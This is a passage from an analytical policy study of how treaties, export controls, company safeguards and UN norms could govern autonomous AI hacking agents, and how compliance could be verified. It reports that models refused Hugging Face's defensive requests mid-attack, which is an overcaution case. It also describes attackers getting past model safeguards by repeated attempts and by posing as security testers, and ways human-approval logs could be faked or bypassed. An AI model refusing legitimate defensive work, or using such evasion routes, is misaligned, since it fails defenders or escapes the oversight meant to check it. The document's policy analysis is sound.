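Under the rejected phrase "designed to", a state could have escaped the rules by converting a system built for another purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that loophole for the chemicals themselves because it depends on the holder's intent, not the maker's. A similar test for autonomous weapons would cover an army that prepared a commercial programming agent to attack a power grid. It would differ from the Geneva characterisation, which depends on capability.

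A purpose test needs evidence, and the rule on type and quantity helps to provide it. A laboratory with tonnes of nerve agent can't plausibly claim to be doing medical research. Software has no comparable quantity, since the same copy can be used for both testing and attacks. The agent's configuration might serve as evidence instead. For example, a state would struggle to explain why an agent for testing its own networks held stolen passwords for a foreign maintenance company.

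The Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibition is also simpler, because it bans every use of toxic chemicals as a method of warfare, however carefully an army aims them. A rule on autonomous hacking would presumably still let armies attack enemy computers if a human chose the targets. An officer who approves each step and an officer who lets the agent run may both want to cut the power to the same air base, so a purpose test that can distinguish an attack agent from a repair agent can't distinguish a supervised attack from an unsupervised one. A treaty would need a second test, based on which decisions people had left to the software.

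### The attempt to control intrusion software

States have already tried to regulate hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology. These controls require sellers to get a government licence before selling a product abroad. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the Arrangement's control list.

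The definition covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists* gives two reasons for this exception: each instance of intrusion software is different, and any infected computer could have become an export violation.

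Security researchers thought the result was still far too broad. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definition confused a technique with one of its uses. Antivirus programs and operating systems also change how other programs run. Detours, a Microsoft library that developers use to repair and monitor software, counted both as intrusion software and as a tool for making it. The controls also covered methods for generating attacks automatically, which researchers wanted to use to decide which flaws to fix first.

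Privacy International, which had pressed the British government to restrict spying tools, warned in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that controls could overreach and affect legitimate research, because research tools are often hard to tell apart from other products. Critics writing in Just Security questioned whether a security auditor's hidden program differs from the tool that installs it.

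When the United States tried to apply the controls, the Commerce Department said that companies would need licences to export products for testing networks, and that researchers might need one to send any exploit abroad or share it with a foreign national. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected, and the department withdrew its proposal. According to Hinck, American negotiators failed to get narrower language in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. One change limited a control to software specially designed for the command and control of intrusion software. Others exempted technology shared to disclose flaws or respond to incidents, and updates authorised by a system's owner. Hinck thought it was still unclear whether the controls covered legitimate tools with other uses.

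This experience supports the dual-use argument against definitions based on technique. But the 2017 exemptions are based on purpose, which makes the controls more like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Older categories like these may also fail to cover AI. A general-purpose model is not "specially designed" to command intrusion software, so the control may well exclude the models most capable of hacking even though it covers cruder purpose-built tools.

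Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software designed to send out data without permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Their proposal would not cover a program that only destroys files, but it might cover many AI agents, because an agent whose model runs in a remote data centre has to send the model what it reads. Permission is a sensible dividing line in peacetime because it distinguishes testers from intruders. An enemy at war never gives permission, so a treaty that allowed some military hacking would need a different line.

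Governments can also control a particular model by name. According to Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2, export controls on an earlier model, Mythos 5, ended, and the company restored access for a set of American organisations with the US government's approval. So regulators can single out even a general-purpose model, at least while one company keeps it on its own servers.

### What companies allow

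An army that buys a missile normally has full control of it. Customers usually use the strongest AI models by sending requests to a company's servers, so the company can refuse a request, look for signs of misuse, or cut off a customer in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes two groups of blocked requests. Developing ransomware and stealing data on a large scale are prohibited uses, and customers cannot get permission for them through the ordinary application process. Exploiting flaws and building offensive tools are high-risk uses that may also help defenders, so vetted customers can get permission for them. In October 2026 Anthropic divided this permission into three tiers. Defense Access allows customers to analyse malicious software and respond to incidents, while Red Team Access also covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.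 The organisations from Project Glasswing moved to the third tier, Specialized Access.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities first, followed by approved defenders. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the testers included the US government. OpenAI did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't tell whether a military hacking unit was among them.

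These restrictions make misuse harder but do not prevent it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still succeeded, and an attacker can try repeatedly. Companies also cannot always tell who owns the target of a request. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this by claiming to be testing defences.

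Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack. Forlini reports that the models refused and that Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead.

### Military customers

Companies have negotiated different terms with armed forces. In July 2025, the American military signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included warfighting and military intelligence, and to exchange information with the Pentagon. This sort of collaboration makes it harder to distinguish making a model from preparing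 an attack. Under the Red Cross guidance, a company engineer who configured an agent for a particular attack might count as taking a direct part in hostilities, while a colleague who only trained the model probably would not.

OpenAI's terms for military use, published in early 2026, show how rules about autonomous weapons can miss cyber operations. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows the military to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit; they do not include hacking. The terms also exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, a major hacking agency, unless they sign a new agreement. This exclusion does not mention military cyber units outside the intelligence agencies.

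The red line on autonomous weapons probably would not stop the substation agent. The contract forbids using AI to direct such weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the Pentagon policy it cites, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's technical safeguard has the same gap. The company keeps its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That is true of a drone out of radio contact, but a hacking agent can work through a connection to a data centre. OpenAI could still block the attack with its own filters, which it retains the right to run and update.

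The government has promised to revise the directive, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The revision might not automatically change OpenAI's obligations, because the company says its contract keeps the current standards even if the policy is relaxed. It is less clear whether stricter rules would also apply.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how little one company's refusal may achieve. The company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. A month earlier, a judge in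 San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation.

The legal outcome was therefore mixed, but the Pentagon did not wait for it. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were replacing Anthropic in classified work and had begun to deploy leading models tuned for military use. Such tuning slightly weakens the dual-use argument, because a model that a company has adapted for an army is easier to identify than an ordinary commercial one. The army may still use it mainly for logistics or paperwork, however.

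### Downloadable models and the European exemption

Companies' terms of use do not help much once anyone can download a model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, are only months behind closed models at hacking. A military unit can run an open-weight model inside its own network and train away its refusals, and no company can then monitor the agent or shut it off. Controls on closed models give defenders time to fix flaws, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing, but they do not keep the capability from others for long.

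The other components are just as easy to obtain. Saito and colleagues cite Moltbook, a platform for AI agents where people registered more than 770,000 agents within weeks. Nearly all of these were presumably harmless, but they show that ordinary users can already give an agent a goal and let it work alone. A treaty that treated every such agent as a potential weapon would cover agents that people run as a hobby.

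The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without using the concept of a weapon. Companies that offer the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, which can include help with cyberattacks. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor uses them. The Act can therefore apply to a model that a company sells to the public, but not to an agent that an army builds from the same model solely to attack a substation. Nayak and colleagues point out that digital regulation covers autonomy but leaves out states, and that the international humanitarian law binding states deals with autonomy only indirectly.

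### What a weapons treaty could reach

A weapons treaty could fill part of that gap by covering an agent that a state's forces have configured and ordered to disable or damage systems in an armed conflict. It would need a test of the agent's purpose and a test of which decisions people had left to it. The rule would apply regardless of the model's origin, whether it was a closed American model or a downloaded Chinese one. The treaty could also ban certain attack code outright, such as code written to disable the safety systems of a chemical plant, because such code is recognisable and has hardly any legitimate use outside testing.

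The treaty would bind companies only through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to apply its prohibitions to people and businesses on their territory, and a cyber treaty could do the same. A company that knowingly configured a prohibited agent for an army could then face prosecution. It would be much harder to hold a company responsible for selling a general-purpose model that an army later turned into such an agent without telling the company.

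The treaty could not restrict the models themselves without also restricting the people who repair software. If states adopted it as a protocol to the CCW, it would not cover peacetime operations, including most of the espionage and preparation that give an agent access to a network. Criminals would ignore it, although governments could prosecute those they caught under the corresponding national laws.

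A ban on AI attack agents could not disarm states in the way that the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Inspectors can watch a government destroy its nerve gas, and the government would need a factory to make more. But a government that deleted all its attack agents could build another in an afternoon from a model, standard tools and a paragraph of instructions, if it still had access to the target.

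## Banning a type of weapon or limiting conduct

States may do better to limit what they do with hacking agents than to ban them, since a government could rebuild a deleted agent in an afternoon. International agreements contain both kinds of rule. A weapon-based prohibition bans or restricts a type of weapon, regardless of who uses it or why. A conduct-based norm limits what people may do, for instance to a hospital or a power grid, with any tool. Suppose an agent attacks a substation that supplies an air base and a clinic. A weapon-based rule could forbid the attack because it used the agent, even if only the air base lost power. Under a conduct-based rule, the harm to the clinic could be the reason to forbid it, so the rule could also cover an officer who opened the breakers by hand.

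### Blinding lasers and scattered mines

The 1995 Protocol IV to the CCW bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, whether or not they have other combat functions. Parties may not transfer them to anyone, including armed groups. Blindness counts as permanent if it is irreversible and uncorrectable and leaves the victim with vision worse than 20/200.

Armies use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these can also blind people. The protocol does not ban these lasers, but users must take all feasible precautions against blinding anyone. The ban also does not cover blinding that is a side effect of legitimate use, such as use against an enemy's optical equipment. So even this ban depends on what a laser was designed to do, and a rule about conduct has to cover all the others.

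The mine rules that CCW parties agreed on in 1996 restrict a weapon without banning it. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

A similar rule for hacking agents could limit the share that remain active after their expiry date. But the percentage would be less informative than it is for mines, because mines of one type mostly fail one at a time, while a fault in an agent's timer would probably affect every copy.

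### The eleven UN norms

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, proposed eleven voluntary norms for the use of information technology by states. The norms include cooperating on security, helping other states prosecute cybercrime, reporting software flaws responsibly, and answering requests for help when another country's critical infrastructure is under attack. States should also protect their own critical infrastructure, keep technology supply chains secure, and not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. They should respect human rights online and consider all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident.

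The other two norms limit attacks directly. Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its services to the public. During a war the substation may be a lawful target, in which case the norm adds no further restriction, but the same power cut in peacetime would very probably breach it.

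The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem for autonomous agents. Suppose officers tell an agent to disable an air base, and it targets a server that also runs a hospital's pharmacy. The officers can say they never meant to damage the hospital, and this may be true.

The last norm protects computer emergency response teams, which help victims of cyberattacks recover. A state should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised team, or use its own team for malicious activity abroad. The norm has no exception for otherwise lawful operations, and an agent could follow it fairly easily if it had a list of the teams' addresses. But the norm covers little, since an agent that reads a team's email to find out whether the defenders have noticed it arguably does no harm to the team's systems.

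### Guidance on the existing law of war

The UN cyber talks treat international law separately from these voluntary norms, as UNIDIR (2026) explains. Outside those talks, states have also tried to clarify the binding rules through the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law. Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched it with the ICRC in September 2024, and 118 states had joined by mid-August 2026, according to the Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war*.

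One of the Initiative's seven workstreams covers information and communications technology. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC chair it and published a first draft of its guidance on 1 April 2026. In November the ICRC announced the Initiative's guidance on all its subjects in *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026).

The workstream interprets existing law and does not create new obligations. In *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, Zhou (2026), a legal adviser at the ICRC, lists the questions the workstream took up, such as how the law applies to operations that disable a system without damaging it, how it protects civilian data, and what states must do about civilian hackers. Zhou also describes practical precautions states can take, such as separating the parts of a network that their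 militaries use from those that serve only civilians.

The ICRC and others are also working on a digital emblem, which would mark a hospital's computers as protected, as a red cross marks an ambulance. The emblem could be particularly useful for autonomous agents, which could check every machine for it when a human hacker might not bother. But it would also make hospitals easier for unscrupulous attackers to find, and a dishonest defender could put it on military servers.

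Autonomy is a minor part of this work. Zhou says the workstream focuses on current problems and mentions greater autonomy as a trend that may increase the risk of indiscriminate effects.

### Recognising what a rule covers

A rule is easier to follow when people can tell what it covers, and the dual-use problem makes that hard for a ban on attack agents. A norm that limits conduct, such as one against attacking hospitals, avoids this problem because it applies whatever tool is used, and most people can agree on whether a building is a hospital.

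States agree less about what counts as critical infrastructure, because each decides for itself. Attackers may not know what is on another country's list, and a list may cover so many systems that rivals ignore it. At the July 2026 plenary of the Global Mechanism, delegations raised particular concerns about undersea cables, satellites and data centres, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

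States also disagree on which effects the law forbids. UNIDIR (2026) describes two readings in states' published positions. On the restrictive reading, an operation is an attack under IHL only if it causes physical harm, and data generally do not count as an object. On the expansive reading, loss of functionality is enough, and the law protects essential civilian data. The power cut at the substation breaks no equipment, so it is an attack only on the expansive reading. In July 2025 Switzerland proposed avoiding part of the dispute by replacing "attacks" with "operations" in the UN cyber report. "Operations" covers more, but the change would not by itself extend to other operations the duties that IHL applies only to attacks.

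### Operations outside armed conflict

Most cyber operations take place between states that are not at war, so neither the CCW nor IHL applies to them. The Global Initiative's guidance also deals only with activities connected to an armed conflict.

This is a weakness of the CCW, not of weapon bans in general. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never "under any circumstances" to develop, possess or use chemical weapons, and the 1997 mine treaty has a similar clause. States could write a ban on certain hacking agents in the same way. But they would be reluctant to, because a broad ban on possession would also affect the agents their intelligence services use for espionage, which few governments want to give up.

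The UN norms apply in peacetime but have an important gap for autonomous agents. Suppose the agent enters the maintenance company's network two years before the war, creates a hidden account and waits. Neither IHL nor the norm on critical infrastructure clearly forbids the intrusion, because there is no armed conflict and nothing has stopped working. The norm on supply chains also discourages hidden functions in technology products, so it might apply, but an account is not a product. Volt Typhoon was an intrusion of this kind.

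General international law does apply in peacetime. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and states may not coerce one another in their internal affairs. But governments disagree on whether merely entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty, and most have not stated a view. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published a position on international law in cyberspace. Even a sentence recognising that a cyber operation may be a use of force if it is comparable to a non-cyber one disappeared from the draft in 2025, and Switzerland had to ask for it back.

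### Hackers who do not work for a state

A treaty binds the states that join it, but it can require them to control what other people do. The CCW's amended mine protocol applies to every party to a civil war, including rebels, and requires states to punish individuals who kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of it. The ban on transferring blinding lasers is meant to stop armed groups from getting the weapon in the first place. A transfer ban is a poor model for hacking agents because anyone can download the components.

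The UN norms apply to governments and reach hackers only indirectly, through the state that supports them or knowingly lets them operate from its territory. A government can deny knowledge. Delegates at the July 2026 plenary complained that state operations, criminal groups and activist hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and that states were using proxies to make their denials plausible.

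IHL is stronger here because it applies to individuals. *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), an ICRC working paper for the Global Mechanism, says that experts have counted dozens of civilian hacker groups in wars between states since 2022. Many of these hackers do not know the law or ignore it, and some have attacked medical facilities and food production. The prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court says that anyone can commit a cyber-enabled war crime, even without acting for a party to the conflict. The ICRC wants governments to take practical measures to stop such hackers. But outside an armed conflict, only ordinary criminal law applies to them, and it works badly if they live in a country that won't prosecute.

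### Changes in technology

Weapon definitions go out of date. The 1995 laser protocol protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, and does not ban lasers that damage cameras. Its drafters had little reason to worry about machines that depend on cameras to avoid civilians. The export controls on intrusion software went out of date faster, since their wording may not cover general-purpose models that are better at hacking than the tools the controls were written for.

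The UN norms, by contrast, predate AI agents by almost a decade but apply to them without amendment. A state that shuts down another country's waterworks in peacetime breaches the same norm whether it uses a worm, an AI agent or a human operator.

The drawback of that durability is that the norms don't cover how an attacker reaches a decision, so they apply in the same way to carefully supervised and unsupervised operations that do the same damage. This is why the ICRC has asked the Global Mechanism to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against "increasingly autonomous ICT capabilities" or whether states need additional limits. It repeated the question in person at the July plenary, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

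### Whether states have kept to the rules

The ban on blinding lasers has a good record. Since 1995, there has been no confirmed case of an army using a laser designed to blind people permanently, although a Chinese company was advertising one that year. The mine rules are harder to assess, but China, Russia and the United States all accepted them after refusing to join the complete ban of 1997. To win their acceptance, the CCW parties had allowed states up to nine years to bring existing mines up to the new standard.

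On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on states to be guided by the experts' report, which included the norm on critical infrastructure. The same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia had been a member of the expert group. Whether the attack broke the norm is debatable, because fighting in eastern Ukraine had begun in 2014, and a state that admitted the attack could have argued that the grid was a lawful target.

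Later experience is not much better. The ICRC reports that cyber operations in recent wars have left hundreds of thousands of people without power and disrupted water supplies, banks and hospitals. In 2022, hackers stole data about missing people and detainees from the ICRC. States have also struggled to agree on how to carry out the norms. Digital Watch records that the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and others were disappointed in July 2025 when a voluntary checklist for doing so was dropped from the main report.

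The comparison between blinding lasers and cyber operations suggests that a ban has the best chance when few states want what it forbids. It doesn't show that bans work and norms do not. Blinding lasers were of limited military use, so armies gave up little. Access to an enemy's power grid is valuable, and states would be tempted to break any rule against it, whatever its form. Secrecy also makes cyber operations easier to deny, and breaches of a treaty would be as hard to detect as breaches of the norms.

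### The two-tier approach

Many states in the Geneva talks favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions on the rest. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the targets, duration and area of all others. In 2022 a group of European states including France and Germany proposed a narrower ban on lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. States would regulate the others so that people kept enough control.

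Supporters can disagree about where the ban should start and still accept the two-tier structure. This flexibility is useful because, as Blanchard and Goussac (2025) found from confidential interviews for *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the debate can misleadingly look like a simple choice for or against a treaty. But the deletions of September 2026 weakened both tiers of the Geneva text.

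The table sketches a cyber version. It is purely illustrative, and no government has proposed this wording.

| Tier | Illustrative wording | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No state may launch software that chooses which systems to disable or damage if its operators cannot limit how far and how long the effects spread. | The rule deleted in Geneva |
| Ban | No state may direct such software at medical services, emergency response teams, or nuclear command and warning systems. | IHL and the UN norms |
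| Condition | For any other target, a person must first fix the permitted networks, the permitted effects and the greatest number of machines affected. | The Geneva control measures |
| Condition | The software must stop by a set date, and its operators must be able to stop it sooner. | The CCW's mine rules |

NotPetya would break the first ban because its makers could not confine it to the networks they wanted to hit. Stuxnet would probably not break that ban, since it spread widely but damaged only particular equipment. However, it would fail a condition, because nobody could have stopped it early inside Natanz. The substation agent would be lawful under this text if its commander had set the limits beforehand, although the ordinary proportionality rule would still protect the clinic.

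Stuxnet also shows a problem with applying the conditions outside war. Iran was not at war with the countries that probably made it, and a list of conditions for sabotaging another country's equipment in peacetime could look like permission for any sabotage that meets them. The drafters could add a clause stating that the text authorises nothing that other law forbids. Or they could apply the bans at all times and the conditions only in armed conflict, but then the conditions would not cover most actual operations.

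The first ban would also be hard to apply in borderline cases. An officer whose agent escapes into a hospital network can claim to have believed the limits would hold. The ban would work better if states judged whether that belief was reasonable, for example by asking whether the operators had tested the limits on a realistic network.

### Proposals for norms on AI and cyber operations

Most proposals specifically about autonomous AI hacking have come from scientists and campaigners. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This is closer to a weapon ban than to a norm of conduct, because it concerns what a system is able to do. Leading models had probably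 already crossed this red line by late 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Nobel laureates and former heads of state supported in September 2025, suggested prohibiting the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because this wording restricts the act of release, it would still apply as models improve, but it doesn't specify what governments may do with agents they say are under control. Nayak and colleagues tried to address this in their 2026 model treaty, which requires a higher score for human control the more likely a target is to be civilian.

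In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the 2025 call would prohibit giving AI launch authority. Both concern AI inside a state's own nuclear command, so a state could respect them and still send an agent into a rival's early-warning network.

A norm against autonomous cyber attacks on nuclear systems would have an unusually good chance of support, because a government that thinks its warning systems have failed may launch too early, and both it and its rival have as much to lose. The main difficulty is that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An agent ordered to disrupt conventional communications could disable part of a nuclear system without recognising it. To prevent this, states would have to tell one another which networks to avoid, which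 would reveal a good deal about how their nuclear forces work.

Governments have been more cautious about autonomous hacking in general. At the July 2026 plenary, states including France, Japan and Brazil discussed AI as a "force multiplier" for attackers, but there were also requests not to duplicate AI discussions elsewhere in the UN. One of the Mechanism's two thematic groups, which Australia and Egypt lead, covers emerging threats to critical infrastructure and would be an obvious place to discuss a norm. Other efforts would protect particular infrastructure without mentioning autonomy. *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes a draft resolution by Ghana on civilian networks in armed conflict. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) looks for lessons from the cyber norms for talks on military AI.

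### Why states may need both

The best argument for a weapon ban is that it works before anyone gets hurt. An engineer can refuse to build a banned system, a company can refuse to sell it, and an officer does not have to weigh military advantage against civilian harm during an operation. A well-known ban also stigmatises the weapon, which may restrain even states that never joined the treaty. But these benefits depend on people recognising the banned weapon, which is seldom possible with hacking agents.

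Supporters of conduct-based norms can correctly reply that victims care about losing power or medical care, not about how the attacker's software made its decisions. The norms also already exist, the major powers have endorsed them, and nobody has to define autonomy. But a rule about conduct assumes that the person who gives the order knows roughly what will happen, and the commander of an autonomous agent may not. If the only rule is not to attack hospitals intentionally, commanders can use that ignorance as an excuse, and those who supervise their agents less will have a better one.

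A combined approach would close this gap by keeping the existing rules on what people may attack and adding a rule on how they may delegate decisions to software. This approach would be difficult to negotiate. In 2025 the United States rejected a separate UN working group on international law in cyberspace because it expected some states to use the group to push for new binding obligations. Russia still wanted such obligations, but without any suggestion that IHL applies to information technology.

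States could start without a treaty or a definition of an autonomous weapon by agreeing on how to interpret the 2015 norm. Under this interpretation, a state that launches an agent without reasonable limits on its effects may not describe the resulting damage to critical infrastructure as unintentional. The Global Mechanism would still have to adopt this by consensus, but any government could announce that it interprets the norm this way and apply the same standard to its own cyber units.

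## Whether limits on autonomous cyber capabilities could be verified

When a government announces limits on what its hacking agents may do, its rivals will want a way to check. Verification means the methods that parties to an agreement use to find out whether the others are complying. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want these methods to give "early and reliable warning signs", which means they should be very likely to reveal a breach before the violator gains much from it.

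No verification method catches every violation, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements and did not come from seismologists, who could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

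Getting a warning in time is especially hard with hacking agents. An agent that has reached a substation's controls can cut the power with one command, so a warning helps only if it comes during the weeks or months of intrusion beforehand.

### Why software resists inspection

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, find that existing arms treaties restrict weapons in four ways: by location, by number, by some measured threshold, and by who may trade in them. Inspectors can find a missile base and count the missiles, but a program can sit in several countries at once, and a state that deletes one copy may have kept others. The state can also hide files in encrypted storage that looks like free disk space. Even finding an attack tool proves little, since security testers use the same ones. Reinhold and Reuter think thresholds suit software best, because a breach of a threshold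 depends on how much people use a tool and for what, not on whether they have it.

A thorough inspection would also be dangerous for the state that allowed it. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) points out that people can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks and would learn where those networks were weak. Inspectors might also see the undisclosed flaws that the state's own operations relied on, and so spoil the capability they had come to check.

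Rivals could spy on each other instead, as they did with satellites during the Cold War. But satellites took pictures from a distance, whereas cyber spies would have to break into a network to see what is there. Borghard and Lonergan warn that the state being spied on may mistake this for preparations for an attack and respond accordingly.

How much these obstacles matter depends on what inspectors want to verify. They could try to check which agents a state has, whether people approve the agents' actions, how the state has used them, or which models and chips the agents run on.

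### What a state possesses

Technical methods may solve part of the secrecy problem. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes methods that run an agreed program on one party's private data and show the other party only the result. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated this with data that each wanted to keep from the others. For a hacking agent, the program might confirm that the agent checks every command against a list of permitted systems, without revealing the list or the flaws the agent exploits.

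Harack would not trust today's commercial hardware with state secrets, because it was not built to keep out a determined great power. A safer version would use cryptographic commitments, such as a short fingerprint computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint, but anyone who later receives the file can check that the two match. A state could hand over an agent's fingerprint before an operation and present the agent itself afterwards in a secure data centre that both sides oversee, though states would first have to build one.

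Even a perfect inspection covers only the agents a state chooses to present. A state could submit ten well-supervised agents and keep an eleventh on a laptop. A ban on possessing autonomous cyber agents would therefore be almost impossible to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make a similar point about agreements to share knowledge. A state can often show that what it handed over is authentic, but showing that it held nothing back is extremely hard and may be impossible.

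Evidence gathered from outside a facility can help a little with verification. Reinhold and Reuter suggest measuring a facility's power supply, cooling, network capacity and staff. In 2013 the security company Mandiant used the growth of network capacity, among other evidence, to link many break-ins at American companies to a Chinese army unit. Such measurements can reveal a new hacking centre, but not whether its software acts autonomously. Staff numbers will also become less informative as AI agents take over more of the work.

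Insiders know much more. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. After Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million over its misuse of customer funds, three whistleblowers received $83 million. A similar reward might tempt a member of a military hacking unit to report violations, despite the risk of prison. But AI agents allow such units to be small, which leaves few potential whistleblowers.

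### Whether people approve what an agent does

An inspector can learn from an agent's code that it can request human approval, but not whether its operators left the approval setting on. The inspector needs a record of the decisions people made during the operation to check this.

Reinhold and Reuter describe tamper-evident logs, which engineers already use in systems where safety or security is critical. In a log of approvals, an officer would approve a step by signing it with a personal digital key, and the system would record the time, the step and the signature. Each entry would also contain a fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to alter all the later ones. A state that controlled the whole log could still rewrite it from the beginning. To prevent this, the state could deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside body every day.

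The state could show inspectors a sample of the entries rather than all of them. For AI systems in data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors pick the sample at random after the operator has committed to its records. Suppose an agent took 1,000 steps that required approval, and inspectors examine 100 of them. If 50 of the 1,000 steps lacked approval, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. The chance falls to about 41% if five steps lacked approval, and to 10% if only one did. Sampling would catch a unit that routinely ignored the rule, but probably not one that skipped approval once, for the command that cut the power. Inspectors should therefore examine every command that causes an effect and sample only the rest.

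Harack and colleagues also suggest delaying the inspection. This would suit cyber operations, because the flaws they exploit may no longer be secret after a year or two. Daley objects that a system which detects a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the finished model gives information but no warning. This objection is weaker against a rule on human approval, since one purpose of that rule is to hold people accountable for their decisions afterwards.

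A more serious weakness is that the log records the use of an officer's key, not whether the officer understood the decision. A unit could even have a program give the approvals. Inspectors would notice 90 approvals in one minute, but the program could space them out. The log also covers only the agents connected to it, so it would again miss the one on the laptop.

Nayak and colleagues give the full auditing score only when someone outside the unit can review a log of each action. Their illustrative scores are 0.30 for Stuxnet and 0.70 for Volt Typhoon. The Volt Typhoon score seems too high, because there is no public evidence that the intruders have let anyone outside their group review their logs.

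### Evidence from an attack

Rules about effects have an advantage over rules about software because people can notice an effect, such as a power cut, without an inspection. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports on a study based on interviews with experts. One of the researchers, Pleil, said the experts saw no chance of verifying controls on cyber tools because the inspections would be too intrusive, and that states should ban certain actions instead.

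Investigators would still have to work out who was responsible. Network records show the sender, recipient, time and amount of data, but not the contents. Reinhold and Reuter suggest that states keep such records and search the traffic for attempts to exploit publicly known flaws. This search was reasonable when most attackers relied on known flaws, but it will miss more attacks now that agents can find new ones within hours.

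The accuser must then convince the other parties to the treaty, and may have to reveal how it knows. Borghard and Lonergan note that states differ in their ability to trace attacks and in their confidence in the results, and that a late response deters less. Even a convincing accusation may achieve little, since governments have publicly blamed other states for many operations and hardly any legal consequences have followed.

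Investigators can learn little about how autonomous a cyberattack was, because the victim's computers don't show whether a person on the attacker's side approved it. Several requests a second suggest that a machine sent them, but an ordinary scanner works that fast too, and an officer may still have approved the decisive step. A careful operator could also slow an agent down to human speed.

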